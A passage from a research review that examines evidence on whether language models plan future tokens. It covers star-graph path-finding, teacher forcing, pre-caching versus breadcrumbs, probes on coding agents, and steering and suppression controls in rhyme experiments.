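where I is the identity matrix, A records which points are linked and D records how many links each point has. The eigenvectors of M with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues provide the coordinates. For the chain 1–2–3–4, the first eigenvector places the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 at 1, 0 and −1, up to scale. To get from node 2 to node 4, compare the edges at node 2, which lie at 1 and 0, with the edge at node 4, which lies at −1. The edge 2–3 is closer, so the next node is 3.

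A program that applies this rule without a neural network scored 99.32 per cent. The evidence from one of the trained models is correlational. Distances between edges in that model had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on the map, and heads in the second layer attended to the edges at the current node and at the target.

Cohen and colleagues did test one prediction of their account, that the model's vectors need more dimensions than the graph has edges. The graphs could have up to 45 edges. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. Other algorithms might need a similar number of dimensions, so the test supports their account only weakly.

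If this account is right, the map stays in the cache and the model chooses each node afresh, without ever representing the rest of the path. A correct first step towards a distant goal would then not be enough to show that the model has a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

### Training on correct prefixes

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that it can entirely remove the pressure to plan, because the model always reads the correct earlier tokens. Their example is a star-shaped graph with several branches of equal length. The model has to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one branch.

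Suppose one branch runs from the centre through J and K to the goal, L. When the model learns to predict K, it has already read J, so it only needs to look up the edge that starts at J. It can get L from K in the same way. The researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Only predicting J requires knowing where the branch leads.

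The remaining token is very hard to learn. To predict J, the model has to chain several look-ups from the goal back to the centre, and getting only some of them right doesn't improve its prediction. If each of five steps had three possible operations, only one of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time to learn from this one token grows exponentially with the number of steps.

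They trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they were right only about as often as a random choice of branch. Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that branch to its end, even if it was the wrong one.
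- When they replaced the correct prefix with uninformative tokens during training, the models could no longer cheat. Most failed to fit the training data, but some learned to solve the easier graphs, starting with the nodes nearest the goal.
- When they trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, accuracy rose sharply, because every step was then a simple look-up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that models trained on novels have the same problem. A model could learn to use a backstory it has just read to resolve a conflict, without learning to set up that backstory in advance.

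The most detailed reply is Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had shown that a network without a causal mask could solve small star graphs. The 2025 paper confirms that ordinary language models fail, even on a nine-node graph with unlimited new examples, but finds several small changes that let them succeed.

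In one experiment, Frydenlund trained the model with a random node on the correct branch as the goal, instead of always using the end. The model still read correct prefixes and could still cheat on the later nodes, yet it learned to solve small graphs, so the cheat alone cannot explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier versions to learn from. A goal close to the centre requires only one or two look-ups, and a model that has learned these can build on them. Training on branches of different lengths, or on certain trees, also helped.

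This explains why Saparov and colleagues, who trained on examples of many depths, succeeded on a similar task. It may also explain why Brinkmann and colleagues succeeded, since their model learned from random trees with forks at many distances from the goal.

Frydenlund also questions whether the star graph tests planning. In another experiment, models learned to list the first nodes of all the branches in order, but could not match each one with the node at the end of its branch. The difficulty seems to be tracing a branch rather than choosing one.

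The reply refutes the claim that training on correct prefixes can't teach a model to solve this task. But every method became less successful as the branches grew longer or more numerous. In the original set-up, which used a fixed set of graphs, random goals worked in only 3 of 20 attempts.

### How many steps fit into one pass

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how deep a search models can learn when every training problem has the same depth. They used star graphs but asked only for the first node on the correct branch. The standard was lenient, since a model passed at a given depth if it did reliably better than chance with at least one branch count.

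| Network | Training problems | Deepest search in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Random trees | 5 steps by climbing, more with merged chains |
| Six layers (Saparov and colleagues) | Graphs with an equal mix of depths | 20 steps |
| Eight layers (Xu and colleagues) | Star graphs of one depth | 3 steps |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B (Xu and colleagues) | Star graphs of one depth | 5 steps, and up to 8 on deeper test graphs |
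| GPT-5.4 without written reasoning (Xu and colleagues) | A few examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The eight-layer network's success at three steps is consistent with the failures on star graphs. The shortest branches had four nodes beyond the centre in both Frydenlund's experiments and Bachmann and Nagarajan's comparison of different numbers of branches. Xu and colleagues' network also failed at four steps.

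The large models failed completely when trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps, but after training on five-step problems they could solve some problems at those depths. They therefore have enough capacity for a deeper search, but do not learn it when training scores only the final answer. When they failed on problems deeper than those in training, they usually gave a later node on the correct branch, as if they had started from the goal and stopped too early.

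In the dispute about correct prefixes, these results support Frydenlund's view that the main obstacle is the lack of easier steps. The models had to produce only the first node, so there were no later nodes to predict from a correct prefix, yet they still reached a limit.

Writing out the intermediate steps largely removes the limit. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering, and after only 20 training updates the models solved 20-step problems, the deepest tested.

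*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from a tree's goal to its root and then reverse it. In the example tree, it would write the path from H through F and C to A, then from A through C and F to H. One attention head finds the next node, and a second tracks whether the model is going up or down the tree.

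Their model also trains on correct prefixes. This does no harm here, because the upward path comes first and each node on it has only one parent. By the time the model has to choose between B and C, the answer is already in the text.

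## Ordinary prose and computer code

A rhyme or a path puzzle restricts what a later token can be, but ordinary prose usually allows many acceptable words at each step. A model may therefore gain little by choosing a word early. Research on ordinary text starts from the broader question of why a model's internal state contains information about later tokens at all.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

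*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why information computed at one position is useful at later ones. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some information because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, after "The chef tasted the", a representation of cooking helps predict "soup" and stays useful for the rest of the paragraph.

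A probe would find the information in either case, but the two have different origins in training. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal state would change the prediction error, or loss. The state h(i) affects the prediction at position i and, through attention, the predictions at later positions. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

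∂L/∂h(i) = ∂L(i)/∂h(i) + Σ ∂L(j)/∂h(i), summed over all j > i

Only the second part trains the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues remove it in what they call myopic training. The model can still attend to earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts the states at those positions to reduce errors at later tokens. The resulting increase in loss, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

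### A task that requires preparation

To check that pre-caching can arise at all, Wu and colleagues designed an artificial task. At each position n, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number x(n) and a switch z(n), which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y(n) = sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)) if z(n) = 1

y(n) = x(n) if z(n) = 0

The value sin(10·x(n)) is useless at position n, but the transformer may use it at any of the next ten positions. It can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten stored sines in its second layer. Without stored sines, it would have to compute all ten within one layer, which is much harder for a small network.

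With p = 0.3, the scaled error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26. Linear probes recovered sin(10·x(n)) from the ordinary model at position n after the first layer. A linear probe cannot compute this sine from x(n).

The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when p was 0.01, although about 90 per cent of them were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Wu and colleagues also found signs of pre-caching in multiplication, where a model appeared to compute on filler tokens, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding model did on commas.

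### Results on natural language

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Version | What the current position can read from earlier ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | States trained to help later tokens too | 3.28 |
| Myopic | States trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
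| Locally myopic | States from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the correct next token about 11 per cent less probability than the ordinary model does. Removing all context raises the loss by 2.05. Myopic training therefore keeps about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

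The locally myopic version tests whether the ordinary model loses accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. It reads earlier states from the ordinary model, so it can use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens reduces accuracy only slightly.

Training a model to prepare more for later tokens can further worsen its prediction of the next one. *LightMTP* (2026), which studied models trained to predict several tokens ahead, found that making later tokens easier to read from a model's state eventually made its next-token predictions worse. For each unit of added information about later tokens, some training methods worsened next-token prediction about a hundred times more than the best method did.

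Pre-caching also seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training the open Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the block. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two versions grew with model size. The models had already been trained without the block, so the gap may partly reflect how well each one adapted to it. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances.

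Factors other than size also affect the gap between ordinary and myopic training. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on TinyStories and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times as large as the one for GPT-2, although differences in the text and the models prevent a close comparison. Probes for grammatical features such as parts of speech worked about equally well on both kinds of model. The feature for a token's position in the original story did depend on pre-caching. The model had to infer this position because it saw only an excerpt.

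A model can have a large myopia gap without planning. Rofin and colleagues also used a toy task in which a model had to find the tokens that most often followed "A". An efficient solution uses one attention layer to mark each token that comes after an "A" and a second to collect the marked tokens. Marking a token doesn't help the model predict the next token at that position, so myopic models could not learn the task. Routine copying of this kind may account for part of the gap on stories.

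A small gap does not rule out planning either. When a model represents "accountant" before writing "an", the representation helps predict the next token, so myopic training would still reward it. The model would need pre-caching to store a rhyme at the line break and use it only at the end of the line.

### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues then looked for pre-caching in a finished model, Gemma 2 2B. Retraining it would have been too expensive, so they removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time and measured how much each later prediction changed. If d(j) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for token j with and without the feature at position i, their measure is

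Q = ( d(i+2) + d(i+3) + … ) / d(i+1)

A feature has a Q of 3 if removing it changes the prediction of the next token by 0.2 and all later predictions by 0.6 in total. A high Q suggests that the feature mainly helps predict later tokens.

If pre-caching explains why later tokens are readable from a model's state, high-Q features should contribute most to reading them. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps relied on. The correlation with Q was negative at every distance, so features that mainly serve later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly serve the next token.

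They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and say that look-ahead arises "not from implicit planning" but from an overlap in the features needed at different positions. The result supports this for typical text at short range. It provides little evidence about rare plans, because a map fitted to a large mixture of texts gains little from using a feature that matters only in an occasional sentence. Gemma 2 2B is also one of the models that did not use the line break in Jacopin's couplet experiments.

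Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of Q. Steering with high-Q features also made the model write more code and punctuation than average. Code may therefore depend more on prepared information than prose does.

### Eight tokens ahead in general text

Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a control for their probes on couplets. They took 1,200 passages from The Pile, had each model continue them by greedy decoding, and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five.

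Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At k = 8, the average number of tokens from the line break to the rhyme in the couplets, accuracy matched a baseline that uses only token frequencies in the continuations. This held at every layer of all three models tested. With about 21,000 test tokens, sampling error is too small to explain this result.

The control shows that linear probes usually cannot recover a specific word eight tokens ahead. The model may still represent something less exact, such as the topic of the next clause. The control also averages over all positions, so it could miss a few where the model had already selected a later word. Hanna and Ameisen did occasionally produce a prepared phrase in a children's story by steering the model.

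*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the distance depends on the task. The study compressed a model's internal activity before each output into a compact representation and measured how much information this representation shared with later tokens. For text generated from a formal grammar, the information fell steadily with distance and mostly concerned the next few tokens. In path-finding, it stayed high for later nodes, and the representation contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Like a probe, this measure does not show whether the model uses the information.

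### Searching for plans in short programs

Nainani and colleagues went beyond probes by suppressing features while a model wrote code. They used MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and analysed the first 60 that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, one prompt has over 40 million combinations to test. They therefore narrowed the search in stages:

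1. Find a small set of features that recovers at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction for the next token when all other features are set to zero. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. Use the model's output matrix to see which tokens each feature promotes. Keep the feature if one of its top tokens appears later in the program.
3. Group features that promote the same later token at the same layer and position, and suppress each group at several strengths. The group counts as a plan if this changes the tokens leading up to the later token and removes it from the output.
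4. Work backwards to find the earliest position where suppression has this effect.
5. Suppress the remaining features just before the later token is due. Those that matter only at that point count as improvisation.

In the carrot couplet, which the same model improvised, one group of features responded to sounds such as "et" and another to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". Together they seem to have made "habit" more likely when the model reached the rhyming word.

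Of the 60 programs, the method classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised, and 36 as neither. The model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a program, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it switches.

In one exercise, the function has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model calls a sorting function, names the list, writes a comma and then adds a rule containing "x[1]". Features that promoted "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma, eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1" and failed the tests. The comma is much like the "an" before "accountant", since it makes sense only if a sorting rule follows.

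In another exercise, the model had to write code to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. Before the first line of code, features in layer 17 promoted "sort", and the model began by writing "digits" so that it could sort that list. With those features suppressed, it began with "max_num =", never sorted the digits and again failed the tests.

A third case is less convincing. The nth tetrahedral number is n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the method traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to layer 0 at token 18 of the prompt. That token is "find" in the opening instruction to write a function, and at that point the model has not yet read which number to find. The attention mask blocks information from later tokens, so the state there cannot contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a faulty recursive program, but the feature probably influences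 code in a more general way. The criteria can count such a feature as a plan because they test what changes when it is suppressed and don't check whether the model had enough information to form a plan.

Many of the unclear cases failed for the reasons that define the "can't say" label. In one, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model write "the" over and over. The bracket was also already in the prompt.

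### Poor plans in the base model

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 that the instruction-tuned model had improvised but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had planned. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the planned exercises may have been harder.

The base model's errors suggest that it can plan badly. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote the wrong formula 1 + 2(n−1), which gives 5 instead of 10 for n = 3. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to write the correct formula. Damage to the network would rarely improve an answer, so this result is better evidence of competing targets than a suppression that only breaks a program. On the exercise with digits, the base model had features for "max" and never sorted the list.

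Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model better at choosing between plans but does not create the ability to plan. Their evidence comes from a few cases in one small model. They analysed the instruction-tuned model with autoencoders trained on the base model, and some features that met their criteria promoted mostly unrelated tokens.

### Predicting properties of a whole response

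Probes have produced claims of planning over much longer distances. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the model's state at the end of the prompt:

- its length and its number of reasoning steps,
- the animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question after an explanation,
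- whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts.

The tests covered chat models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance, and they still worked, though less well, on prompts from a different dataset. In further tests on response length and the choice of animal in a story, predictions were better for larger models within each model family. When asked, the models estimated the length of their own answers poorly.

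Dong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. They tested Dong and colleagues' claim with their patching experiment on story animals, which rarely produced the other animal. Their probe results also varied between models, with F1 scores near 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

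The objection applies even more clearly to some of the other properties. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe could estimate length from the type of request. It could also estimate the number of reasoning steps from the difficulty of the problem. Whether an answer is correct depends on the facts as well as on the model, so a probe could predict correctness even if the model had no plan to be right or wrong.

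Dong and colleagues also applied their probes during the response. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an overview, then focus on local wording, and finally return to a clearer plan as context accumulates. But they had trained the probes on states from the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen only because the same information takes a different form mid-response. The model could also still read an early plan from the cache when generating later tokens.

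### Coding agents and edits 25 steps ahead

The longest range comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), a study of language models that repeatedly read files, edit a program and run tests. The researchers collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on two sets of real software problems. They trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later.

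A step here is one turn of the agent, not one token. The median run has 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens, so 25 steps cover very roughly 17,000 tokens. The researchers report AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passing program than to a failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Laguna-XS.2, the best scores were approximately as follows:

| Problem set | Current program | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
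|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues describe the agent's "latent programming horizon" as roughly 25 steps, where the curves flatten, though scores remain slightly above chance at 50 steps. For the current program, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. The researchers also kept all attempts at one problem in the same part of the data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising problems.

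These controls leave simpler explanations open. A program's label changes only when the agent edits it, and the median run contains just two edits. The program 25 steps later may therefore be the same as the current one, or have the same test result. A probe could also detect that a problem is easy, and easy problems are more likely to be solved at any later step. A more informative test would use only cases where the result changes in between, and would compare the probes with a prediction based on the problem description alone.

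Silva and colleagues state that their probes do not show whether the agent uses the decoded information. They leave it to future work to steer along a probe's direction and measure the effect on the next edit.

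## Planning or only biased output

Suppose a researcher adds a "rabbit" vector at a line break, and the model's next line ends in "rabbit". This could happen without a plan, because the vector may only raise the probability of "rabbit" at every later position until the model reaches a place where the word fits.

Such a push could even produce a sensible line. If it added 4 to the logit of "rabbit" at each position, it would multiply the word's odds by e⁴, or about 55. After "His", where the odds might be 1 to 100,000, the word would remain very unlikely. After "like a starving", where they might be 1 to 20, its probability would rise to 0.73. "Rabbit" would therefore appear where it fits the grammar and meaning, and the line would read well even though none of the earlier words were chosen to lead to it.

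### A direct push on the output

If an edit only pushes the output towards a word, the text should stay the same until that word appears. The word may also appear too early or too often, because the push continues after the model has written it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered children's stories too strongly, the models sometimes wrote the target word where it made no sense, or wrote only that word. Their instructions to the Claude model that judged coherence include the example "there was a day when all the day of day day day".

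They did not count a continuation as adapted to the target word if it matched the unsteered text up to that word. This is a minimum requirement, since an edit can change earlier words without making them lead to the target. The regeneration test and the context swap check whether the changed words make the target more likely. Freezing the model's other features, as in the experiments on "an", shows how much of an effect comes from the edit acting directly on the output.

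### A changed cue in the prompt

An edit may also change the stored information about the prompt that the model uses later. If researchers replace the stored sound of "fright" with that of "pain", a model that improvises will retrieve the new sound at the end of the line and write "rain", so the rhyme will change without any planning. The "rabbit" test on Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to rule out this explanation because it suppresses one word and leaves the sound alone.

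Patching can transfer other cues too, so Jacopin patched between poems that differ only in one rhyme word. As a control, he patched in states from poems whose last word had the same rhyme as the original. The number of lines with the poem's own rhyme fell from 136 to 114 out of 420. Chance could explain this difference, so there was no clear sign that patching itself disturbs rhymes. He also patched a position before the two poems differ, where nothing should change. An earlier version of his program failed this check, which revealed an error in the code.

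Comparing closely matched poems does not rule out one form of biased output. The model may store the rhyme's sound at the line break and use it only when it reaches the rhyming word. To rule this out, researchers have to examine the words between the line break and the rhyme.

### A state the model would never reach by itself

A large edit can put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, which researchers call "off-manifold". The output may then change because the edit disturbed the network, regardless of what the edit represents. If so, edits using other vectors of the same length should have similar effects.

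*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of switching a model from one language to another, describes the usual control. It draws a random direction r and scales it to the length of the real edit Δ:

Δ_random = ‖Δ‖ · r / ‖r‖

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the real one, so it disturbs the state by the same amount without pushing it towards the target.

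Comparing an intervention with one random vector is not enough to show that it works. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examined how models choose between values that belong to different "mental spaces", such as an image. At one layer, three random vectors changed the choice in anywhere from 2 to 57 per cent of cases, so the result of a comparison with only one could have depended on which was used. Hand-built vectors did no better than random ones. The researchers gained reliable control only by training the intervention to find the right directions.

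If an edit works better than random vectors, its direction matters, but this doesn't show that the model reaches a similar state without the edit. The "green" edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku show that the model can use a word stored at the line break, but they don't show whether it normally stores one there.

### A topic instead of a target

A feature for "rabbit" may also represent rabbits as a topic. Amplifying it could make the model write about rabbits, and a line about rabbits will often contain the word. If this explanation is right, related words such as "hare" and "burrow" should also become more common, and "rabbit" should not favor any particular position in the line.

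Jacopin encountered this problem in early attempts to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The most active features at the position he steered represented subjects such as nature and the outdoors. Amplifying them across several layers produced more outdoor vocabulary but never the intended rhyme.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models have separate representations for a behaviour they are about to show and one already present in the text, and recommends steering with the features that predict upcoming behaviour. For verse, researchers could look for features that respond before "rabbit" in lines that have not mentioned rabbits. But the features found so far for planned words seem to represent the word in any context, so single words may not have separate predictive features. A more practical control is to steer between targets that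 share a topic, or towards one sound across many topics.

### Counting in twos and the capital of Texas

Hanna and Ameisen use a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 to show that probes can detect future output even when there is no plan. A careless intervention could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose the model stores the step size, and a researcher changes it from 2 to 3 at the start. The model would then write 0, 3, 6, 9. This one edit changes a distant number and all the numbers leading up to it, but the model still only adds the step to the previous number, so it can write 3 without representing 9.

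The edit changed a rule rather than a representation of a later number. Nainani and colleagues guard against such cases by requiring the feature they suppress to promote the later token itself.

The other example from Hanna and Ameisen, "The capital of Texas is Austin", has the opposite problem. Under a test that records only the final word, an early representation of "Austin" would count as planning, even though it does not cause the model to write the "is" in between. This example too would fail the test by Nainani and colleagues, which requires the next token to change.

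### Jacopin's corrected replication

In April 2026, Jacopin reported that he had replicated the planning site of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two small open models. One of his prompts for Gemma 2 2B ended with these lines, leaving the model to supply the last word:

She wandered in the dark about,
And found a hidden passage

He suppressed features for "-out" rhymes and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at almost every position, but jumped to 0.457 at the last one. Plotted by position, the results resembled those from Claude, with one tall spike and no effect elsewhere.

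Claude's spike, however, was at the line break, before the model had written any of the line, while Gemma's was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word. In his July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged this difference and that Gemma showed no effect at the line break, and he renamed the position of Gemma's spike the "commitment site". He also withdrew an observation that rhyme features were active at the final token, because his program had read them after the MLP instead of before it, where their activity was exactly zero.

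An edit immediately before the target word cannot show planning across a line, because the rest of the line is already written and the edit cannot have influenced it.

In a follow-up study in September, Jacopin separated three claims that his replication had treated as one: that the edit works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that the line break contains the planned word. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, the edit worked at only one position. That position was the final token in six combinations and the token before it in the other. Only two combinations gave the injected word a substantial probability, 0.48 and 0.85.

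Even the single spike is weak evidence of planning. In three of the combinations, Jacopin injected ten random features each and measured the probability of the token that each feature favours most. In 25 of the 30 cases, the effect also peaked at the final token, although the probability never exceeded 0.003. The spike's location therefore reflects where almost any injection has the most influence, while its height depends on the feature. A feature from layer 16 of 26 also worked best at the final token, so the pattern is not only due to late features having no layers left in which to spread.

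Jacopin also searched all active features for ones that pointed to the coming rhyme. They were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines. In Gemma 2 2B, their share was 0 per cent at line breaks and 0.28 per cent in the middle of lines.

These prompts left the models only one word to write, so there was little to plan. In Jacopin's test with whole lines, on four combinations of model and transcoder, the injected word almost always opened the line if it appeared at all. One result still seemed to favour planning, because more lines from Gemma 2 2B ended in an "-ound" rhyme after the edit. But a line could count as a success merely by repeating "around", so he counted again under stricter rules:

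| Endings that count as "-ound" rhymes, out of 720 lines | No edit | "Around" injected, "-out" suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 38 |
| Only if the last word is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Only if "around" does not come earlier in the line | 20 | 4 |
| Only if "around" is not in the line at all | 17 | 0 |

The table does not support Jacopin's conclusion that the edit removes "-ound" endings the model would otherwise produce, such as "Her father was nowhere to be found." After the edit, nearly all the lines begin with "around", and the last two rules exclude such lines automatically. The fairest comparison is 17 with 23, a difference that chance could easily explain. So there is no good evidence that the edit changed the rhyme in either direction.

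The experiment could have detected a change in as few as about 6 per cent of these lines, and in as few as 1 to 5 per cent for the other combinations. These thresholds are far below the 70 per cent success rate of word injections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An earlier version of the study concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin concluded only that he had not found a plan. The narrower conclusion is better, because he found his features by searching for vectors that promote particular words, and a model could store a plan in another form.

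### Does a network never reverse an early commitment?

The April paper also claims, more broadly, that a transformer commits to an answer early, that certain attention heads sustain this commitment, and that no later layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong. Jacopin calls this prolepsis.

Jacopin tested this on one prompt. He injected "around" in layers 22 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then added an opposing feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509, while "back" reached only 0.000014. Head 5 in layer 21, which he considers the main carrier of the decision, did not respond to the opposing feature.

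This is weak evidence that the network cannot reverse a commitment. The experiment imposed the commitment to "around" and kept adding "around" in the same layers where "back" was supposed to override it. Jacopin does not report the effect of adding "back" alone in those layers, so it may have been too weak to change the output even without "around". The result for the attention head is uninformative because the head is in layer 21, and an edit to layers 23 to 25 cannot affect an earlier layer at the same position.

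Jacopin's evidence from factual questions has another possible explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, he replaced the states at the words naming the subject of a question. Replacing them in the first four layers changed 22.5 per cent of answers, while replacing them in the last four changed none of 596. Jacopin infers that the answer is irrevocably fixed by then. But the model may already have copied the information about the subject to the final token, as Gemma3 27B copies a rhyme to the line break. Replacing the original states would then have no effect, even if the answer could still change at the final token.

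Other results in the paper fit the claim poorly. When Jacopin skipped the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, the number of rhyming couplets rose from 2 to 8 out of 10, which suggests those layers had been suppressing the rhyme. In Llama 3.2 1B, rhyme words became readable in layers 11 to 14 and disappeared by layer 15. Jacopin says Llama searches for a rhyme but never commits to one. But if a signal counts as a commitment only when it survives, no commitment can ever be reversed. The chess experiments by Sandmann and colleagues contain clearer reversals, in which later layers overrode a correct move that had been the network's top choice.

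Jacopin acknowledges that a strong signal might persist in any transformer, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The persistence he observed may therefore not require a special mechanism for commitment.

### What suppression shows that injection does not

Injecting "green" tests whether a representation at the line break is enough to change the ending. Only suppressing "rabbit" can show that the unedited model needed the supposed plan, because suppression acts on a representation the model formed itself.

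Many suppression experiments do more than remove a feature. Setting a feature with activity a to zero subtracts a. In their tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues instead set features to a negative multiple of their activity. Setting a feature to −10a, for example, would subtract 11a. Only the first a removes the model's own representation. The other 10a pushes the model away from the word, and might make the word less likely even if the model had never planned it. The "rabbit" features were active at the line break, which supports the planning interpretation. Setting them to zero would still be a cleaner test, though it could leave part of the plan in place.

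In Jacopin's experiments, the features he suppressed were already inactive at the position where the edit worked, in all seven combinations. Suppression therefore removed nothing there and only added a push away from the original rhyme, so his results cannot show what happens when a model loses an active plan. The push still mattered, because injection alone produced 96 per cent of the full effect in one combination but only about 7 per cent in another.

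*Steering the Language Axis* uses a more exact form of removal. For a direction d of length 1 and an average state μ, the study computes

h′ = h − ( (h − μ) · d ) d

This sets the state's component along d to its average value and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. Applying it to a "rabbit" direction at the line break would remove the model's bias toward the word without biasing the model against it.

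Suppression can also miss a plan that is encoded in several heads or features at once. Even if suppression changes the ending, the model may have planned only forwards, as with "Austin". The most informative test would set an active feature to zero at the line break and check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit a different ending. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on "an" come closest, because zeroing an active "accountant" feature made the correct article less likely, but they cover a distance of only two tokens.

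## When the sampled words depart from the plan

A plan stored at a line break helps only if the following words lead towards the planned ending, and random sampling does not guarantee that. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.8 at each of seven steps, random sampling will choose it every time in only about 21 per cent of lines (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Many departures are harmless, but some make the planned ending hard to reach. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely word, prevents these departures, but a user or researcher can still cause them by writing part of the model's answer, which is called prefilling.

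Neither kind of departure changes the plan stored in the key-value cache. The model's states depend only on the tokens in the text, so an unlikely word has the same effect whether the program sampled it or a user typed it. To react to the mismatch, the model has to compare the word with the earlier text or the earlier states. Jacopin claims that no later layer reverses an early commitment, but this doesn't show whether the model can make that comparison, because each new token passes through all the layers again.

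### Three ways to finish a couplet

Suppose a model has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and plans to write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." It gets as far as "and hoped that dawn would", and then the program samples "bring" instead of "end". The line could now finish in three ways:

- "and hoped that dawn would bring an end to night" (another route to the same word)
- "and hoped that dawn would bring the light" (a new target)
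- "and hoped that dawn would bring the night" (an incoherent line)

The first ending would be the best sign that the plan survived, because the model would have reached "night" by different words. The second is ambiguous. The model may have switched to "light" as a new target after "bring", but it may also have planned only the sound "-ight", or not planned the ending at all. In the third, the stored word would have overridden the sense of the line, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a line about "starving" hunger with "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". The odd "mouse" lines from Claude Opus 4.6 may have a similar cause, although the edit that produced them also disturbed the text in other ways.

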